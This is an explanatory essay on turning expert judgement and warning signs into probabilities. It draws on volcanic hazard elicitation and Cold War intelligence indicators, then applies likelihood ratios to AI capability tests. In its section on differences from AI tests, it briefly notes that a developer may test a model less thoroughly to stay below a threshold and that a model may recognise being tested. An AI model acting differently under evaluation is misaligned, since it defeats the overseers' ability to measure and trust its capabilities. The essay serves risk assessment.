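Seven volcanologists supplied the network's probabilities in 2007. Given the signals reported by 31 August 1976, including fresh glass, the average probability was about 40% for a magmatic eruption within three months and 50% for no eruption. The probability of a magmatic eruption had already risen to about 30% by 9 July, before anyone reported the glass. Most signals were weak evidence on their own. Shallow earthquakes were the most informative of those available in 1976.

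Hincks and colleagues conclude that the evacuation was defensible but that the highly confident views on either side were not. A 40% chance of an eruption that could kill thousands is enough to justify an evacuation. They acknowledge, however, that some of their probabilities may be too high. The experts also knew how the crisis had ended and couldn't reason entirely as scientists did in 1976.

The network did worse when there were no signals at all, giving a median probability of about 1 in 100 billion for a magmatic eruption within three months. Nobody has enough experience of volcanoes to justify such a number, and Hincks and colleagues treat it as illustrative. Multiplying many uncertain judgements can produce an extreme result like this one, which none of the experts would have given directly.

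### Weighting experts by their performance

When the Soufrière Hills volcano on nearby Montserrat became active in July 1995, scientists wanted to avoid another public quarrel, so they adopted Roger Cooke's method for weighting experts. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes this as the method's first use in a volcanic emergency. The method weights experts by how well they answer "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know, instead of by votes from their colleagues. One seed question on Montserrat was what percentage of volcanic deaths worldwide were due to pyroclastic flows, which are fast avalanches of hot gas and ash.

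For each question, an expert gives a median and a 90% range. If the expert's uncertainty is realistic, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the range, 45% between its lower end and the median, 45% between the median and its upper end, and 5% above the range. The calibration score is the probability that a mismatch at least as large as the expert's would arise by chance. Three invented experts who answered 20 questions would score as follows:

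| Expert | Below the range | Lower part | Upper part | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

Expert C's ranges missed half the answers, which suggests severe overconfidence. Each expert's final weight is the calibration score multiplied by a score for giving narrow ranges. The score for narrowness seldom differs by more than a factor of three between experts, so it mainly matters for ranking experts who are about equally well calibrated.

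These weights can be very unequal. B's calibration score is about 4,500 times C's, and among the more than 70 scientists scored on Montserrat, the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. An analyst can reduce the gap by treating the test as if it had fewer questions. Counting the 20 questions as about seven would make B's score 11 times C's. On Montserrat, a similar adjustment reduced the ratio from 48,000 to 27. Aspinall gives a practical rather than statistical reason for this, which is that stakeholders often find such a result more tolerable.

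Performance weighting gave local technicians a say they might not have had in a traditional hierarchy. But the organisers wrote the seed questions in a hurry, and someone who knows how past eruptions killed people may not be good at forecasting the current one. Hincks and colleagues used equal weights for Guadeloupe because their group was small and its members had different specialities.

### How the forecasts compared with events

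AI risk modellers have no record of forecasts like the one from the Montserrat volcano. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes regular meetings, usually every six months, at which scientists gave probabilities for events such as a large explosion, typically over the next year. They had to update each forecast when the next significant event occurred.

Monitoring data could change eruption probabilities substantially. In an example from *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013), a Bayesian network gave a 22.8% probability that the eruption would restart. Entering deep swelling of the ground and high gas output raised it to 42.1%, and adding low-frequency earthquakes raised it to 63.0%.

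Aspinall and Wadge compared 110 forecasts with what happened, using the Brier skill score. The Brier score for one forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The skill score compares this with the score of a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast ÷ Brier score of the reference)

In one elicitation, the scientists gave a 34.1% probability that the next significant development would be renewed lava flow within a year. The skill of this forecast, measured against a reference forecast of 50%, would be 0.53 if that didn't happen and −0.74 if it did.

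Of the 110 forecasts, 84 had positive skill, including 61 of the 75 that concerned threats to life. Some of the other 14 were for dangerous events, and Aspinall regards the forecasts as cautious. Aspinall and Wadge add that no event surprised the scientists or was larger than their scenarios allowed for.

This is encouraging, but the test may have been easy. Aspinall and Wadge call the reference forecast "uninformed". If that means 50%, forecasts of 5% and 45% for a rare disaster both have positive skill whenever the disaster doesn't happen. Using the rate of such events at similar volcanoes as the reference forecast would be a harder test. The number of forecasts with positive skill also doesn't show how badly the others failed. Still, few fields that forecast disasters have checked so many probabilities.

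The assessments' effect on safety is harder to measure. A pyroclastic flow killed 19 people in June 1997, and the formal risk assessments began that December. The volcano killed nobody between then and when Aspinall and Wadge wrote their paper. But they could directly link few, if any, official decisions to specific advice from the assessments, and the island's observatory gave separate daily guidance.

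### Differences from AI capability tests

Scientists on Montserrat forecast the same volcano for years and regularly saw how their forecasts turned out. Experts on AI risk seldom get such feedback, and volcanologists get it only for frequent events. At Campi Flegrei, scientists have to use evidence from other volcanoes.

A volcano also doesn't react to being monitored. Selva and colleagues could publish their thresholds without affecting its behaviour, although the relationship between a signal and an eruption can vary for other reasons. By contrast, an AI developer can stay below a known threshold by testing a model less thoroughly, and the model itself may recognise the test.

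An evacuation protects people without changing whether the volcano erupts, so scientists can still check their forecast afterwards. A high estimate of AI risk can lead a company to add safeguards that make the predicted harm less likely, which makes the original estimate harder to check.

AI risk modellers could still use performance weighting, with results from uplift trials and later incident counts as seed questions. Experts would give 90% ranges before each result was known, and after perhaps 20 results the organisers could start to see whose ranges were realistic. A good score would be most relevant to similar questions, such as how many novices will complete a laboratory task. It would be much weaker evidence that an expert can judge how many people would attempt an attack.

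## Probabilities from warning indicators in intelligence analysis

Since the late 1940s, intelligence services have tried to judge the chance of war from signs that an enemy is preparing to attack. An army planning a surprise attack can hide these signs. In the 1960s and 1970s, the CIA tested whether analysts would do better if they judged each sign separately and a formula calculated the overall probability.

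### Indicator lists

Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* (1987) traces the use of warning indicators to the early crises of the Cold War, especially the Berlin blockade, when American analysts began listing the things a country might do before going to war. They called each activity on the list, such as calling up reserves, an "indicator," and they called evidence that it was happening an "indication." After North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 largely surprised the intelligence agencies, an interagency group, soon named the Watch Committee, began meeting weekly to review the evidence. Grabo worked for it throughout its 25 years.

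The simplest way to score an indicator list is to count how many of its activities are under way, but a count gives a hostile broadcast the same weight as a call-up of reserves. The volcanologists at Campi Flegrei avoided this problem by weighting their signals. Analysts also can't convert a count into a probability unless they know how often the same activities occur when no attack follows.

More indications don't necessarily make a warning clearer. Grabo writes that abundant signs may even cause scepticism, because people wouldn't expect an enemy planning a surprise to make it so obvious. New signs may also become scarce just before an attack, so Grabo prefers analysts who have followed a situation for months over watch officers who see only the latest reports.

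### Reversing the question

The direct question is how likely war is, given the signs. Analysts can instead reverse it, like the volcanologists who reviewed the La Soufrière crisis, and ask how much likelier each sign would be if war were coming than if it weren't. The answer is the sign's likelihood ratio. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a 1970 paper based on research at the CIA, gives the rule for using it:

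new odds of war = old odds of war × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of war divided by the probability of no war, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. In this invented example, analysts start from 10% and then see three signs:

| Sign | Chance of seeing it if war is coming | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Odds of war afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army cancels leave | 60% | 20% | 3 | 1 to 3 |
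| Army moves fuel to the border | 60% | 15% | 4 | 4 to 3 |
| Hostile broadcasts increase | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 2 to 1 |

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67%. A missing sign is also evidence. If the army hadn't cancelled leave, the ratio would have been 40% to 80%, which would have halved the prior odds.

Zlotnick sees a psychological advantage in this method. Analysts who have publicly said that war is unlikely may resist changing their minds, but here they only have to judge how well a piece of evidence fits each possibility. They still need a starting probability, which the formula can't supply.

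### When two signs share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if, once we know whether war is coming, seeing one sign doesn't make another more likely. The first two signs in the table probably don't meet this condition, because an army holding a large exercise both cancels leave and moves fuel.

Suppose that in peacetime both signs come only from exercises, and that the army cancels leave for every exercise and moves fuel for three-quarters of them. Once analysts know that leave has been cancelled, the chance of seeing fuel move in peacetime is therefore 75%, not 15%. If the same chance before a war is 90%, the fuel movement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 (90 ÷ 75). The final odds are then 3 to 5, or 38%, instead of the 67% reached by counting most of the same evidence twice.

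The remedy is to judge each sign given the ones already seen. This gets harder as a crisis develops. Zlotnick shows this with the example of a large country that threatens a small neighbour. The hypothesis of "no invasion" covers two cases: the large country is doing very little, or it is applying extreme pressure without intending to invade. After weeks of threats and military alerts, only the second is still plausible, and a country applying extreme pressure would probably move troops to the border even if it didn't intend to invade. The troop movement therefore barely changes the odds of invasion, although it looks like an obvious warning in hindsight.

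Double counting is even easier when several sources report the same event. In *A Theorem for Prediction* (1967), Zlotnick therefore advises counting events instead of reports, so that a series of photographs of the same missile site counts once.

### The Michigan experiments

The psychologist Ward Edwards wanted a computer to combine the evidence because people tend to change their minds too little. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) describes an experiment in which people saw poker chips drawn from a bag that was either 60% blue or 60% red. When 25 more chips of one colour than the other had appeared, the probability that the bag was mostly that colour was over 99.99%, but participants put it at 80% to 90%.

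For the main experiment, Edwards's team at the University of Michigan invented a world set in 1975 and spent about ten hours teaching it to students. The 34 participants worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 reports from spies, satellites and missile-warning radar. They compared each of five possible wars with peace, starting from odds of 5 to 1 in favor of peace. Eight students estimated likelihood ratios, which a computer multiplied. The others combined the evidence in their heads and gave odds, probabilities or a fair price for insurance against war.

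The table shows the typical answers of the other groups when the computer's result was 99 to 1:

| How the students answered | Evidence favours war | Evidence favours peace |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratios, multiplied by computer | 99 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Odds | 4.0 to 1 | 11.9 to 1 |
| Probabilities | 4.6 to 1 | 7.7 to 1 |
| Insurance prices | 1.9 to 1 | 6.6 to 1 |

In *Probabilistic information processing systems*, Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (1968) argue that their system was dramatically more efficient, citing the contrast for war with the next best system's 4.5 to 1. The figures come from lines fitted to the results, and the column for war apparently extends those lines well beyond the data. The graphs for war stop at 10 to 1, and Edwards concedes that the scenarios contained too little strong evidence.

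The groups agreed closely about which way the evidence pointed and differed mainly in how much they changed their estimates. The scenario was invented and had no correct answers, so nobody can say which group changed its estimates by the right amount. The team had also tried to make the reports unrelated to one another, and multiplying ratios works best when they are. With real evidence, small errors can build up quickly. If 20 signs each have a true ratio of 1.1 but an analyst judges each to be 1.2, the combined ratio is about 38 instead of about 7.

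Edwards also reports a smaller experiment that did have correct answers. Multiplying the ratios gave odds about as accurate as one could hope, sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough, and far more accurate than direct estimates. But in an earlier study by another group, the method did slightly worse than direct estimates.

The team's preparations showed why analysts should judge the ratio of a report's probabilities under the two hypotheses, not each probability separately. Six of the experimenters tried to estimate the separate probabilities and found it impossible, because irrelevant details affected the answer. For example, a report of a reception cake decorated with candied edelweiss is less probable than one that mentions only candied flowers, whether or not war is coming, but such details cancel out in a ratio.

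In a follow-up with 11 of the students, those who could see how their ratios changed the overall odds moved the odds only about 65% as far, on a logarithmic scale, as those who couldn't. Edwards concluded that they were partly choosing ratios to get the overall odds they wanted, and recommended hiding the overall odds.

### The CIA's trials

In 1967, the CIA reanalyzed the evidence from the months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Zlotnick reports that the analysis started in January 1962 with odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union soon sending strategic missiles to Cuba. Analysts then judged the evidence in order. In one report, a prominent Cuban, perhaps Che Guevara, described NATO's bases as a belt around the Soviet Union and said that in September Cuba would be "the buckle in this belt". The analysts judged this statement 1.5 times as likely if missiles were coming as if they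 were not, but gave the report only a 50% chance of being accurate. To account for that doubt, they raised the ratio to the power of 0.5, which reduced it to about 1.2.

By mid-September, the odds were 3 to 1 against missiles, in line with the official estimate. By the end of the first week of October, they were even. That would have been a useful warning, but the analysts who judged the evidence in 1967 knew how the crisis had ended. The result also depends heavily on the starting odds. The evidence multiplied the odds of missiles by ten, so a start of 100 to 1 against would have ended at 10 to 1 against. Zlotnick suggests that analysts with so little evidence might do best to report how much it changed the odds.

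Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes a trial that avoided hindsight because it took place during a live crisis. In September 1969, some intelligence officers expected a Soviet attack on China within a month. Six CIA analysts began with probabilities from 20% to 85%. Each week, they gave a new intuitive estimate and listed the events that had influenced them. All six then received a combined list and judged how likely each event was to have really occurred, and how probable it would have been with and without a coming attack. A formula used these judgments to update their original estimates.

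No attack came, and for five of the six analysts, the formula had always given a lower probability than intuition. It always gave a higher one for the other analyst, who had started at 85%. This is weak evidence for the method, because any procedure that lowers estimates looks accurate in a month without a war. As Zlotnick points out, most situations stay the same from one week to the next, so a fair test needs many trials to include enough surprises.

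The trial did show why the analysts disagreed. One considered Soviet premier Kosygin's visit to Peking irrelevant, while another thought it a strong sign that there would be no war. Before the trial, analysts who differed in this way had accused each other of ignoring important facts. Fisk was more confident that the method was useful for recording reasoning than for forecasting.

The CIA's Office of Political Research later used the method in regular reports on North Vietnam, the Sino-Soviet border and the Middle East. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives a simplified example in which an analyst puts the chance of an Israeli offensive at 10%. Israel's finance minister then describes the economy as one of "war and scarcity". The analyst thinks such a statement is 99% likely if Israel is planning an attack and 80% likely if it isn't, so the probability of an offensive rises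 to 12%.

These reports also correctly predicted that nothing would happen, and moved towards that conclusion earlier than the analysts did by intuition. Again, there was no war to test them. The reports also had practical problems. News reports describe events more often than their absence, so the organisers sometimes asked how likely it was that *only* the listed events would occur. The organisers had to drop old evidence as the 30-day forecast period moved forward and made it irrelevant. Some analysts chose their numbers to get the result they wanted, but this became rare after the organisers stopped putting names on the charts.

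### Diagnosticity and competing hypotheses

Evidence is diagnostic if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. A sign that analysts would expect under every hypothesis has a likelihood ratio of 1 and tells them nothing, however alarming it looks. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles written for the CIA between 1978 and 1986, made this idea central to a method that doesn't require numbers. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* tells analysts to list the possible explanations, preferably as a group, then the evidence, and to compare them in a table like this invented one:

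| Sign | Attack | Bluff | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops move to the border | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Hostile broadcasts increase | Expected | Expected | Not expected |
| Field hospitals stock up on blood | Expected | Not expected | Not expected |

The troop movement fits all three explanations, so it can't help analysts choose between them. The blood supplies are the best evidence of an attack. An analyst who started with the attack theory and looked for support would find three signs in its favour. They might not notice that the troop movement is worthless for choosing between the explanations and that only the blood supplies count against a bluff.

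A table like this leaves out how common each explanation is. Suppose exercises are 50 times as common as attacks, and stocks of blood are 20 times as likely before an attack as before an exercise. Leaving bluffs aside, an attack is still only 29% likely once the stocks are seen. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, gave fifty analysts a task in which the starting probabilities were far from equal. They note that Heuer's method departs from Bayes' theorem in such cases. They also find the method's popularity surprising, given that US and UK government handbooks recommend it but few researchers have tested it.

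The tests so far are discouraging. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who hadn't. Those who used it were marginally less accurate, and their probabilities were less consistent with one another. These results suggest that filling in a table isn't enough to make people apply the idea of diagnosticity well, but they don't undermine the idea itself, which follows from Bayes' theorem.

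### How warning indicators fail

An enemy who learns what is on the list can make a sign useless by producing it when no attack is coming or by hiding it before a real one. If the army in the earlier example holds so many exercises that it cancels leave in half of all peaceful months, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.2. If the army instead hides cancelled leave so that analysts see it only 20% of the time before a war, the same as in peacetime, the ratio falls to 1. Not seeing cancelled leave is then no longer reassuring, but analysts who don't know about the concealment will still halve the odds of war when they don't see it.

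Suspicion of deception can also mislead analysts. In 1962, analysts who couldn't believe the Soviet Union would send missiles to Cuba could use it as a reason to dismiss refugees who claimed to have seen them. Zlotnick warns that this reasoning is circular, because the analyst's conclusion determines which evidence counts. Zlotnick suggests asking how much more likely such reports would be if missiles were coming than if they weren't, without judging whether each report is true.

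Indicator lists also tend to reflect the past. Before 1962, the Soviet Union had never sent strategic missiles to another country, so its previous conduct was a poor guide. Grabo includes terrorism among the newer warning problems and calls it possibly the hardest of all. A small group of terrorists doesn't need to call up reserves or move fuel to a border, so a list designed for invasions would miss it.

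False alarms are unavoidable when the feared event is rare. Suppose an attack comes in one month out of 200, and a list of warning indicators raises the alarm before 90% of attacks but also in 5% of peaceful months. Only about one alarm in 12 will be real. Officials may start ignoring the alarms, even though each one raises the probability of an attack from 0.5% to about 8%. The refugees' reports had this problem too. Before 1962, agents and refugees had reported missiles in Cuba more than 200 times, and aerial photographs had confirmed none of these reports.

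A warning that looks like a false alarm may have prevented an attack. If a country strengthens its defences in response to a warning and the enemy calls off the attack, it is hard to prove that the warning prevented anything. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* against dividing warnings simply into successes and failures.

### Applying the reversed question to a test score

Evaluators can interpret an AI model's score by estimating how likely that score would be if the model could give an attacker serious help, and how likely if it couldn't. Suppose "serious help" means at least tripling a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task, and evaluators think a new model has a 20% chance of being able to give it. They expect 90% of models that can give such help to outscore most virologists on a troubleshooting test, but only 30% of other models. If the new model outscores them, the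 likelihood ratio is 3, and the probability that it can give serious help rises to 43%.

The 30% now looks too low. In the Active Site trial, novices used models that included o3, which had outperformed most virologists on such questions, yet the models probably didn't triple the novices' success. If 75% of models that don't give serious help would pass, the ratio is 1.2 and a pass raises the probability only from 20% to 23%. A fail would still lower it from 20% to 9%, provided the evaluators had tested the model well, so the test would be more useful for ruling out serious help than for detecting it.

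The reversed question is easier than the direct one when researchers have run trials with many models, because they can calculate what percentage reached the score among models that gave serious help and among models that didn't. So far, too few trials exist to calculate either percentage reliably, so experts would have to guess both.

The reversed question also works better for a model's present abilities than for future harm. An ability helps to produce a score, much as a disease produces symptoms, so experts can sensibly ask how likely the score would be with and without that ability. An epidemic in 2028 can't affect a score from 2026, and few people could say how likely the score would be if the epidemic were going to happen. Zlotnick found a similar difficulty with President Kennedy's public warnings against putting missiles in Cuba. The warnings mattered mainly because they might influence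 Soviet policy, not because they revealed it, and Zlotnick thought analysts should judge their effect on the odds directly. For harm, experts can use the reversed question to estimate what the model can do and a direct question to estimate what would follow.

Evaluators who combine results from several tests also have to allow for shared causes. Training on security puzzles could raise a model's scores on two cyber benchmarks without making it much more useful to criminals. If each score has a likelihood ratio of 3, multiplying the ratios gives 9, but the second score may add almost no evidence once the first is known.
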